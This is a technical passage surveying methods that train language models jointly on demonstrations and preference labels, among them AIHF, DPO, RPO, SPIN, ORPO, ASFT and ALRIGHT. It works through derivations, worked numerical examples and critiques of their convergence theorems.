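*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment* argues for using demonstrations because preference labels are noisy and expensive, and collecting them raises privacy concerns. It calls its approach Alignment from Demonstrations and separates "mass-covering" from "mode-seeking" objectives. SFT is mass-covering. It heavily penalises a policy for giving any demonstration a low probability, so a policy too limited to reproduce them all spreads its probability widely, including over answers that nobody would write. A mode-seeking objective penalises the policy for writing what the demonstrators would not, so a limited policy imitates some kinds of answer well and drops the rest. The method trains a reward model suited to demonstrations and extrapolates from it, and the paper reports strong results on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness.

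### Adding preferences to the same reward

AIHF adds a second term to the upper level:

$$\max_\theta\; w_1 L_1(\pi_\theta)+L_2(r_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

$L_1$ is the average log-probability of the demonstrations under the policy, and $L_2$ is that of the preference labels under the Bradley-Terry model. The weight $w_1$ is the α from the two-response examples above, where the ratio of the dataset sizes was the natural choice.

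The two levels affect each other only through $L_1$, which uses the demonstrations to evaluate a reward by the policy it produces. If $w_1=0$, the upper level is ordinary reward modelling, which can finish before policy training starts, and the lower level is ordinary policy optimisation. These are the last two stages of the standard pipeline. Using an SFT model as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ restores the first stage, SFT.

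Li and colleagues describe AIHF as merging all three stages, and their simulated robots start from a random policy, but their language models still start from SFT models. If the SFT model also serves as the reference policy, the demonstrations are counted twice, once through the reference and once through the reward. In the earlier case where both datasets favour A 80% of the time, with β and $w_1$ equal to 1, AIHF with the SFT policy as its reference gives A a probability of about 0.90. That is closer to the staged policy's 0.94 than to the 0.80 of the joint policy with a uniform reference, so most of the double counting remains.

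### Choosing from two answers and choosing from all of them

A person who writes a demonstration picks one answer out of every possible text, while a judge picks one out of two. To learn the same reward from both, Li and colleagues need a rule that connects a choice from a long menu with a choice from a short one. They use the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options from a menu leaves the relative odds of the remaining options unchanged. If $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of choosing $y$ from the full menu, then

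$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

The softmax has this property because the sum over all the other answers cancels. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The rule fails when two answers are nearly identical. Suppose people are evenly divided between an apologetic answer and a blunt one, and someone adds a copy of the apologetic answer with one word changed. The people who prefer apologies will split evenly between the two versions, so the odds of choosing the original over the blunt answer fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Under the rule, those odds would stay at 1:1, and each of the three answers would be chosen a third of the time.

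Almost any text has near-duplicates. Suppose the apologetic answer can be worded in a thousand ways and the blunt one in ten. If half the demonstrations are of each kind, spread evenly over the wordings, then each blunt wording is a hundred times as common as each apologetic one. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the demonstrations imply a reward 4.6 points higher for any blunt wording. Judges who see one answer of each kind split evenly, which implies a gap of zero, so the two datasets conflict even though people's tastes are the same in both.

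The conflict disappears if the reference policy already spreads its probability over wordings in the same way and the preference formula ignores the reference, because equal rewards then fit both datasets. AIHF treats the two terms this way when it uses a language model as its reference and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for preferences. The double-counting example, however, needed a preference formula that included the reference probabilities. The formula should include them when the reference policy makes an answer rare because people dislike it, but not when the answer is rare because it is one of thousands of possible wordings.

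### How demonstrations change the reward

To improve the reward, the algorithm needs the gradient of the objective, the change in θ that raises it fastest. For the preference term this is a routine calculation. The demonstration term depends on θ only through the solution of another optimisation problem, and bilevel methods often need expensive second derivatives in such cases. The exact formula for the optimal policy avoids them. For one prompt,

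$$\log\pi_\theta(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\frac{r_\theta(y)}{\beta}-\log\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r_\theta(y')/\beta}$$

The first term does not depend on θ. Differentiating the last one gives a weighted average of the reward gradients, and the weights are the probabilities of the optimal policy itself:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r_\theta(y')/\beta}=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y')\big]$$

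Averaging over the demonstrations then gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_1=\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y')\big]\Big)$$

An update in this direction raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the policy's answers. When the policy's answers match the demonstrations, the two averages cancel and the demonstrations stop changing the reward.

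The same formula holds for the cart and pole, with the reward summed over a run. For each push, take the value of making that push minus the value of the state before it. The push's log-probability is this difference divided by β, plus its log-probability under the reference policy. Adding the differences along a run cancels the intermediate values and leaves the run's total reward minus the value of its starting state. The gradient of the starting state's value is the average gradient of the total reward over the policy's own runs. The cancellation requires that the demonstrators and the policy have the same starting states and physics.

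Li and colleagues derive the factor 1/β in their proof but leave it out of the statement of Lemma 4.1 and the algorithm's update. The omission has the same effect as multiplying $w_1$ by β. This does no harm if the developer tunes $w_1$ by trial and error, but if the developer sets it from the dataset sizes, then at β = 0.1 the demonstrations get a tenth of the intended weight.

The second average in the gradient is also a reason to update the reward and the policy together. For a language model, that average has to be estimated from samples of a policy that changes whenever the reward does. A fixed batch of samples could still work for a while with importance sampling, which *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) lists among the approximations used in earlier IRL work. Here it would mean drawing answers once from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$.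 The estimate becomes poor once high-reward answers are rare in the batch, which happens when the policy has moved far from the reference. Joint updating should therefore matter most when optimisation changes the policy a lot, and little when a large KL penalty keeps it close to the reference.

### One step by hand

Each round of the AIHF algorithm has these steps:

1. Improve the policy against the current reward with a reinforcement-learning method such as PPO.
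2. Draw a demonstration, an answer from the improved policy and a preference pair.
3. Compute the demonstration term, which is the reward gradient at the demonstration minus the reward gradient at the policy's answer, and multiply it by $w_1$.
4. Add the preference term, $\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y_w)-r_\theta(y_l))\big)\big(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_l)\big)$, which is large when the reward model predicts the label badly.
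5. Move θ by the step size η times the total.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with its own adjustable reward that starts at zero. The reference policy is uniform, and β, $w_1$ and η all equal 1. The demonstrations split evenly between responses 1 and 2, and the only preference pair favours response 2 over response 1. The table uses averages in place of the single random samples that a real run would draw.

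| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for zero rewards | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of demonstrations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Demonstration term (share minus policy) | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| Preference term | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| New reward | −1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| New policy | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The preference term has size 1/2 because equal rewards give the judge's label a 50% probability. Response 3 appears in neither dataset, and its reward falls only because the policy produced it.

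After one step, responses 1 and 3 have the same reward, although half the demonstrations give response 1 and none give response 3. A second step separates them, and the policy becomes about (0.20, 0.64, 0.16). With more steps, the policy approaches (0.25, 0.75, 0), where the effect of the demonstrations, which lowers the probability of response 2 towards 0.5, exactly balances the effect of the preference pair, which raises it. The reward of response 3 keeps falling without limit, but more and more slowly.

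The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues gives a version of AIHF with a different demonstration term. If a developer trains the reward to completion while holding the policy fixed, the reward gap between the demonstrations and the policy's answers can grow forever. The tutorial prevents this by passing the gap through $\log\sigma$, which treats every demonstration as the winner of a comparison with one of the policy's own answers. This keeps each update under control but also changes the policy that training converges to. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy is uniform, β = 1, and 80% of the demonstrations give A. Maximum likelihood gives A a probability of 0.8, while the $\log\sigma$ version converges to odds of $\sqrt{4}=2$, or a probability of 0.67. At β = 0.1 it converges to 0.78, so the bias is small when the KL penalty is weak.

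### The convergence theorem

Alternating single steps might never converge, because the reward changes before the policy has adapted to it. In the IRL paper, Zeng and colleagues call the gap between the current policy and the optimal one a "distribution mismatch", which is another sense of the phrase. They address it by making the policy adapt faster than the reward.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result for AIHF, under two assumptions. First, under any policy, the system can get from every state to every other, does not cycle with a fixed period, and approaches its long-run distribution at a geometric rate. Second, the gradient of the reward with respect to θ is bounded and changes smoothly with θ, for every state and action. Let $K$ be the number of rounds and set the step size to $\eta=\eta_0K^{-q}$, with $\eta_0>0$ and $q$ between 0 and 1. Their Theorem 4.1 then states that

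$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\log\pi_{k+1}-\log\pi_{\theta_k}\|_\infty\big]=O(K^{-1})+O(K^{-q})$$

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2\big]=O(K^{-q})+O(K^{-1+q})+O(K^{-1})$$

where $L$ is the whole upper-level objective. The first line bounds the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the log-probabilities of the current policy and those of the optimal policy for the current reward. The second bounds the squared gradient of the objective. The best choice is $q=1/2$, which makes both shrink at the rate $K^{-1/2}$. Four times as many rounds then halve each bound.

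A gradient near zero means that the algorithm has almost reached a stationary point, where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, any stationary point is the best available fit, because the Bradley-Terry and demonstration likelihoods are both concave in the weights, and so is their sum. With a neural-network reward, the algorithm may instead stop at a local maximum or a saddle point. The rewards may also keep changing as the gradient tends to zero, as in the three-response example, where the reward of response 3 falls forever.

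The proof assumes a policy update that uses the exact value of every action in every state, so it does not cover the way AIHF trains large models. Li and colleagues used PPO for their smaller language models. Their hardware could not run PPO on a model of 7 billion parameters, so they used DPO on pairs of the policy's own answers, chosen by the reward model.

The constants in the bound also grow with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. For a single prompt, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and answers of only ten tokens, that square root is about $3\times10^{25}$, so the bound would guarantee a small gradient only after something like $10^{51}$ rounds.

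The first assumption also fails for text generated token by token, because a longer text never turns back into a shorter one. The assumption can hold if a new prompt follows each finished answer. AIHF may still converge on language models, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem is only about fitting the data. It does not show that the data reflect what people value, that the reward is right for answers outside the data, or that the final policy is better than one trained in stages.

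### One reward and one level of noise

Jeon and colleagues provide a way to state what AIHF assumes about people. They treat many kinds of human feedback as an approximately rational choice $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal C$:

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\,b\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\,b\,r(c')}}$$

The coefficient $b$ (β in the paper, renamed here to distinguish it from the KL weight) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $b=0$ the choice is random, and a very large $b$ means the person always picks the best. The judge of a comparison sees both options, but the alternatives to a demonstration are implicit and include everything the person might have done instead.

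Each kind of data can supply information the other lacks. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a room with a rug. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can show that people dislike paths over the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration does, because the alternatives to the demonstrated path include paths that never reach the goal.

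*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises which rewards each kind of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited quantity. With the cart and pole, for example, suppose we add to the reward for each push a discounted bonus for the state it leads to, and subtract the bonus for the state it leaves. Over a long run the bonuses cancel, so the optimal policy stays the same and no number of demonstrations can reveal the change. Comparisons of short recordings that end at different angles can reveal it, because the last bonus does not cancel. For answers scored once, as a whole, the only such ambiguity is the harmless added constant described earlier.

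These gains depend on the demonstrators and the judges having the same reward. Suppose contractors write answer A 80% of the time, but judges prefer it only 30% of the time. With equal weights, β = 1 and a uniform reference, AIHF gives A a probability of 0.55, which matches neither group, and more data will not change it. Changing $w_1$ moves the result towards one group or the other, but when the groups' rewards differ, the right value can't be chosen from the sizes of the datasets. A developer can check for this mismatch by testing whether the joint reward predicts held-out comparisons worse than a reward fitted to comparisons alone.

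People with the same tastes may still differ in $b$. If judges choose A 80% of the time and hurried writers are a quarter as reliable, the writers produce A about 59% of the time. AIHF has no separate coefficient for the writers' haste, so with equal weights it estimates the probability of A at 0.69, as if the writers liked A less than the judges do.

AIHF also uses β, the weight of the KL penalty, to set how noisy demonstrators are relative to judges, though there is no reason the two should be related. The policy's formula divides the reward by β, but the preference formula in the objective does not. The algorithm therefore assumes $b=1/\beta$ for demonstrators and $b=1$ for judges. At β = 0.1, if the rewards of two answers differ by one point, a judge picks the better one 73% of the time and a demonstrator picks it 99.995% of the time. If both groups actually choose A 80% of the time,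 with $w_1=1$ and a uniform reference, the exact gradient leads to a policy that gives A a probability of 0.83 and a reward that predicts only a 54% preference for A among judges. The published update, which lacks the factor 1/β, leads to a policy that gives A a probability of 0.99.

### Answers better than the demonstrations

The demonstration term lowers the reward of the policy's answers even when they are better than the demonstrations. In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues accept that IRL always treats the demonstration as the preferred answer, and call this reasonable if the experts' data are of high quality. It may be reasonable early in training, when the policy is weak, but later the policy may write better answers than a contractor who wrote the demonstrations in a hurry.

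For a reward that is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, setting the whole gradient to zero shows how far the policy can go beyond its demonstrators:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\phi]=\frac{\beta}{w_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{preferences}}\Big[\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)\big(\phi_w-\phi_l\big)\Big]$$

With demonstrations alone, the right-hand side is zero, which is the feature-matching condition of maximum-entropy IRL. If politeness is one of the features, the policy's answers are, on average, exactly as polite as the contractors'. Adding preferences can make the policy's answers more polite, but only to the extent that the reward still underestimates how much judges like politeness.

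The standard reply is that preferences can counter this objection, and the example of the student's email shows how many may be needed. Suppose 80 of 100 contractors write the apologetic answer A, 20 write the blunt answer B, and none think of answer D, which apologises and attaches a draft of the assignment. Suppose also that judges prefer D to A 75% of the time, the reference is uniform, β is 1, and $w_1$ is set according to the sizes of the datasets.

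| Comparisons between D and A | Policy's share of A | Share of B | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 160 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The policy favours D only after more than 160 comparisons. With unlimited comparisons, it also makes a new error by giving A and B equal shares, although contractors wrote A four times as often. Jeon and colleagues warn that such errors can arise because nobody observes the options a demonstrator chose from, so the model may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward. Here the algorithm assumes that the contractors considered D and rejected it. If it assumed that they chose only between A and B, unlimited data would give shares of 0.24 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.71 for D.

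The reply also works only if judges have seen D. AIHF draws its preference pairs from a fixed dataset, which will usually lack an answer that the policy discovers during training. A neural reward model might still give D a high score because D resembles other answers that judges liked. A developer could also stop updating the reward and keep optimising the policy, which lets the policy follow the learned preference for politeness beyond anything in the demonstrations. But freezing the reward model in this way brings back the risk of overrated answers that joint training was supposed to reduce.

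The demonstration term that limits D's reward also corrects answers that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example, a frozen reward model overrated the invented family emergency, and the optimal policy gave that answer 61% of the time. The demonstrations never include this answer, so under AIHF its share of the demonstrations minus its share of the policy's answers would be −0.61. The demonstration term would keep lowering its reward for as long as the policy produced it. The term lowers the rewards of D and the invented emergency in the same way until judges compare them with other answers.

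## Joint losses that train the policy directly, without a separate reward model

AIHF keeps two networks in memory and samples new answers from the policy in every round. Several simpler methods drop the reward model, and most of them also drop the sampling. They use the exact solution for the optimal policy, which pairs every reward with a policy, to replace the reward model with the policy's own probabilities.

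### Deriving DPO

Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\Big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Putting the difference into the reward model's objective, and training a policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO objective, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023:

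$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{preferences}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. DPO is therefore ordinary reward modelling, except that the policy also serves as the reward model. It needs preference pairs and a frozen copy of the reference policy, but no newly sampled answers.

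DPO merges the last two stages of the pipeline but does not remove the double counting. In the email example, judges chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, so DPO fits an implicit reward gap of one point. If the SFT model is the reference, the odds of A become $\tfrac13e^{1/\beta}$, as in the staged pipeline.

The objective also depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and that of the rejected answer by 30. At β = 0.1, the gap rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, although the policy now gives the preferred answer about 22,000 times less often.

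### Adding the demonstrations

Li and colleagues obtain a joint version by dropping AIHF's requirement that the policy be optimal for an explicit reward. They call the result Direct AIHF:

$$\max_\pi\;w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{preferences}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

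This is the sum of the SFT and DPO objectives, and setting $w_1=0$ leaves only the DPO objective. With two responses, a uniform reference and β = 1, the combined objective gives the same pooled share of demonstrations and wins as the joint fit described earlier.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reached the same form from a different direction and called it Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). They wanted to stop a policy from exploiting answers that a reward model overrates. Their theoretical method chooses the best policy against a pessimistic reward, one that fits the preference labels but otherwise makes the policy look as bad as possible:

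$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\ell(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[r]\Big)$$

Here $\ell(r)$ is the loss on the preference labels, $\eta$ sets the strength of the pessimism, and the baseline is a set of answers that the data cover well. If no comparison includes the invented family emergency, its reward can be low without increasing $\ell(r)$, so the policy isn't rewarded for producing it.

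Under mild conditions the maximum and minimum can change places. The best policy for a fixed $r$ then has the exact solution $\pi_r$, for which the first two terms in the bracket add up to $\beta\log Z$. Since $\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})=r/\beta-\log Z$, the whole bracket becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

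This is an SFT loss on the baseline answers, plus a constant. If the baseline answers are the demonstrations, the problem is identical to AIHF with $w_1=\eta\beta$. AIHF's demonstration term, which lowers the reward of the answers the policy currently generates, is therefore a form of pessimism about untested answers.

Liu and colleagues prove that their theoretical method falls short of any competing policy by at most order $C^2\sqrt{\mathcal N/N}$, up to logarithmic factors. $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\mathcal N$ measures the complexity of the class of reward models, and $C$ grows as the comparisons cover the competitor's answers less well. The bound halves with four times as many comparisons and quadruples when $C$ doubles. It is therefore of little use against a competitor whose best answers are missing from the comparisons.

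Raising β in DPO can't do the work of the SFT term. For each preference pair, the gradient of the DPO objective is

$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(h))\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $h$ is the gap in implicit reward. As Liu and colleagues point out, β changes only the size of this step. The SFT term changes its direction, by adding a push towards particular answers.

The developer chooses which answers the SFT term imitates. Liu and colleagues suggest the preferred responses in the comparisons or the initial model's own responses. Imitating the initial model's responses adds no human information and acts as a second penalty for departing from that model. Only Li and colleagues' version uses a separate set of demonstrations. Liu and colleagues report that RPO beat DPO on MT-Bench and on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers to 805 instructions.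 Their reference policies had already been through SFT, so the SFT term supplemented the first stage rather than replacing it.

### Self-play

Li and colleagues' other variant, Self-Play AIHF, replaces the SFT term with a contrast between each demonstration and an answer $\tilde y$ that the policy itself writes:

$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{demonstrations},\;\tilde y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(\tilde y)\big)\Big]$$

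Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, of an answer to the prompt. The DPO term is unchanged. Sampling makes this variant slower than Direct AIHF, but it lowers the probability of an untested answer when the policy starts to produce it. In Li and colleagues' language-model tests, full AIHF scored higher than both variants.

SPIN uses a similar contrast but learns only from demonstrations, so its loss has no preference term. In each round it fits a score that separates the demonstrations from the answers of the previous policy $\pi_t$, then trains the new policy to raise that score under a KL penalty for departing from $\pi_t$. Defining the score as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$ merges both steps into a single DPO-style loss. Zeng and colleagues show that inverse reinforcement learning yields the same loss when the optimal-policy constraint is removed. They also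 equate the self-play loss with SPAC (Self-Play with Adversarial Critic), although in their experiments they list SPAC among the methods that use only preferences.

SPIN's reference changes every round, which makes β more delicate than in Self-Play AIHF. If $d(y)$ is the share of demonstrations that give $y$, the exact minimum of SPIN's loss in each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\Big(\frac{d(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\Big)^{1/\beta}$$

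At β = 1, the policy matches the demonstrations after one round. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts at 50% for an answer given by 80% of demonstrators overshoots to odds of about a million to one, and a second round that minimized the loss exactly would move it even further in the opposite direction. Real training stops well short of these minima, but overshooting is one possible reason for the collapse that Zeng and colleagues observed in SPIN's second round. Self-Play AIHF with a fixed reference undershoots instead, because its demonstration term has the same bias as the $\log\sigma$ version of AIHF described earlier.

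### Preferred responses in place of demonstrations

Two further losses combine SFT and preference learning in one stage and need no reference model. Both use the preferred response in each comparison as the demonstration.

Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) in 2024. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the average probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected responses, where the average is a geometric mean. ORPO minimises

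$$-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-w_2\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\Big)$$

where $w_2$ is the weight of the preference term. In practice, developers also average the SFT term over tokens.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, score the two responses separately instead of comparing them. Their loss, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning, is

$$-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-w_2\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_w\mid x)}\Big)+\log\sigma\Big(-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

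It looks more elaborate than it is. The logistic function undoes the log-odds, so the loss equals

$$-(1+w_2)\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-w_2\log\big(1-\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the preferred response with a larger weight. The second penalises the rejected response, but has almost no effect if $\pi(y_l\mid x)$ is the probability of the whole response, because a response of 50 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-15}$. The second term matters only if π is a per-token average, as in ORPO.

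Wang and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry losses such as DPO lower the probability of rejected responses faster than they raise that of preferred ones. They base this on gradients with respect to the probabilities, where the preferred response's gradient is $\pi(y_l)/\pi(y_w)$ times as large as the rejected response's. The two gradients are equal in size with respect to log-probabilities, as the DPO gradient above shows, so any imbalance in a real run must come from how the network's weights link one response to another.

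ORPO and ASFT do not use separate demonstrations, so their results cannot show whether demonstrations add information to preferences. Their SFT term also trains the policy to imitate the preferred response, although the label only shows that the judge preferred it to the alternative. For example, a judge may prefer the blunt answer B to the invented emergency C without thinking B is worth copying.

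### What DPO loses by dropping the constraint

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that every policy reached by fitting a reward model and optimising it exactly also minimises DPO's loss, but not the other way round. Their counterexample is the source of the three-response case described earlier, where the only comparison favours the first response over the second. If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for those two responses, DPO's loss is

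$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac ba\Big)^\beta\Big)$$

It reaches its minimum whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. A policy of (0.1, 0, 0.9) is therefore as good as (1, 0, 0) by this measure.

The proof depends on the reference giving the third response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. Liu and colleagues use a more realistic reference of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), where DPO's minimisers include (0.5, 0, 0.5). The staged pipeline has the same weakness here, because the comparison doesn't include the third response. A reward model may therefore score that response 1.5β above the first, and optimising that reward gives the same policy. When the reference covers every response, and both the reward and the policy can take any form, DPO's substitution is only a change of variables.

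Adding an SFT term on the first response removes the ambiguity and gives (1, 0, 0). This works because the imitated answer belongs to the same prompt. If the demonstrations cover other prompts, the SFT term can affect the third response only through weights the prompts share. The SFT term also makes a wrong label more harmful when the imitated answer is the preferred one. Liu and colleagues set the true rewards at 1, 0.5 and 0, so a judge would prefer the second response to the first 38% of the time. After that label, RPO would always give the second response, for a reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's average of 0.675.

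Even if a bad minimiser exists, training may not find it. If each response has its own adjustable score, a DPO step raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's, and leaves the score of a response absent from the data unchanged, so the absent response becomes less probable. In a neural network, responses share weights, so the absent response can rise with the preferred one. Xu and colleagues tested small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. DPO raised the probability of one response absent from the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some absent responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

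DPO's real disadvantage therefore arises during training. PPO samples answers from the policy, so if an answer that isn't in the dataset becomes common, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. DPO's loss is computed only on the answers in the dataset. PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has written or compared answers.

In early 2024, Xu and colleagues also compared the two methods on language models of up to 34 billion parameters. They tuned PPO by using larger batches, normalised advantages (estimates of how much better than average an action is) and a slowly updated reference model. PPO did better than DPO in every test. On Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with 28% ties. In programming contests, where a system could submit ten of a thousand attempts, their PPO model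 solved 22.4% of problems and the earlier AlphaCode solved 16.4%, though this is not a comparison with DPO. Xu and colleagues also found that DPO improved when the preference data were closer to the model's own outputs, so part of the gap came from the data rather than the loss.

### Forgetting

A joint loss could also prevent a later stage from undoing an earlier one. DPO's reference model gives limited protection against this. The loss uses it only on the prompts and answers in the preference data, so the policy can drift on the SFT prompts without penalty.

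Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, measure this with a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$f_\lambda(\theta)=\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

They prove that for some datasets, and any λ between 0 and 1, training with DPO and then SFT leaves $f_\lambda$ above its minimum by at least a fixed amount, however long each stage runs. This order is the reverse of the usual pipeline, and it occurs when a developer fine-tunes an already aligned model on new demonstrations. For the usual order, the evidence in the paper is experimental.

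The proof uses a model with a single parameter θ, one preference pair and one demonstration for a different prompt. The features give the demonstrated answer log-odds of $\theta/2$ and the preferred answer log-odds of $-\theta/2$, so any change in θ that helps on one prompt hurts on the other. DPO lowers θ from its starting value of 0, and SFT then raises it at least back to 0. With equal weights on the two losses, the best θ is −5, and the sum of the losses is at least 0.25 higher when θ is 0 or above.

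The same example also produces a gap when the stages run in the usual order, SFT and then DPO. Suppose SFT raises θ from 0 to 10, and DPO then runs for the same number of steps with the SFT model as its reference and β = 1. Each DPO update has the same size as the corresponding SFT update but the opposite sign, so θ returns to exactly 0.

| Policy | Probability of the demonstrated answer | Probability of the preferred answer | Average of the two losses |
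|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.35 |
| After SFT, then DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Lowest average loss | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

DPO erases everything that SFT taught, which is an extreme case of forgetting. But the policy with the lowest average loss gives the judge's preferred answer with a probability of only 0.08. Its DPO loss is low because DPO measures improvement over the reference, and 0.08 is 11 times the reference's 0.007. A lower weighted sum of the two losses therefore doesn't always mean better behavior. Many people would choose the even split in the second row, even though its weighted sum is much higher.

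Real models have billions of parameters and need not trade off performance on one prompt against another so directly. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the conflict. They also searched their experimental datasets for similar conflicts and found some prompts with similar wording but very different answers. The similarity came mostly from sentence structure, and they describe this evidence as less conclusive than the constructed case.

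### Alternating between the losses

The obvious remedy is to compute both losses at every step and minimise their weighted sum, which Fernando and colleagues call Mix. It needs more memory and time. They propose two cheaper methods that update on only one loss at a time:

- ALRIGHT picks a loss at random for each step, DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. On average, its steps follow the gradient of $f_\lambda$.
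- MAXRIGHT picks whichever loss is further above its own minimum, after weighting by λ and 1 − λ. It needs estimates of both minima from separate training runs. To save time, it evaluates both losses only every ten steps or so and relies on stored values in between.

For ALRIGHT, the paper proves that the expected gap between $f_\lambda$ and its minimum shrinks at the rate $\log T/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps. The proof assumes only the model's output layer changes, which makes both losses convex. The paper has no such theorem for MAXRIGHT. MAXRIGHT swung back and forth between the two losses when it evaluated them only every thousand steps.

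ALRIGHT has the same objective as Direct AIHF with $w_1=(1-\lambda)/\lambda$. It only requires changing the order in which the model is trained on the data, with no explicit reward or bilevel problem.

Fernando and colleagues tested both orders of SFT and DPO on Pythia-1B, a small open model, using 24,000 GPT-4-written demonstrations from Alpaca-GPT4 and 8,000 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. When SFT came last, sequential training favoured the SFT loss even with five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. When DPO came last, sequential training reached a lower DPO loss than the alternating methods, but its SFT loss was generally higher. In the comparison where the sequential baseline ran DPO first, MAXRIGHT came closest of all the methods to minimising both losses at once.

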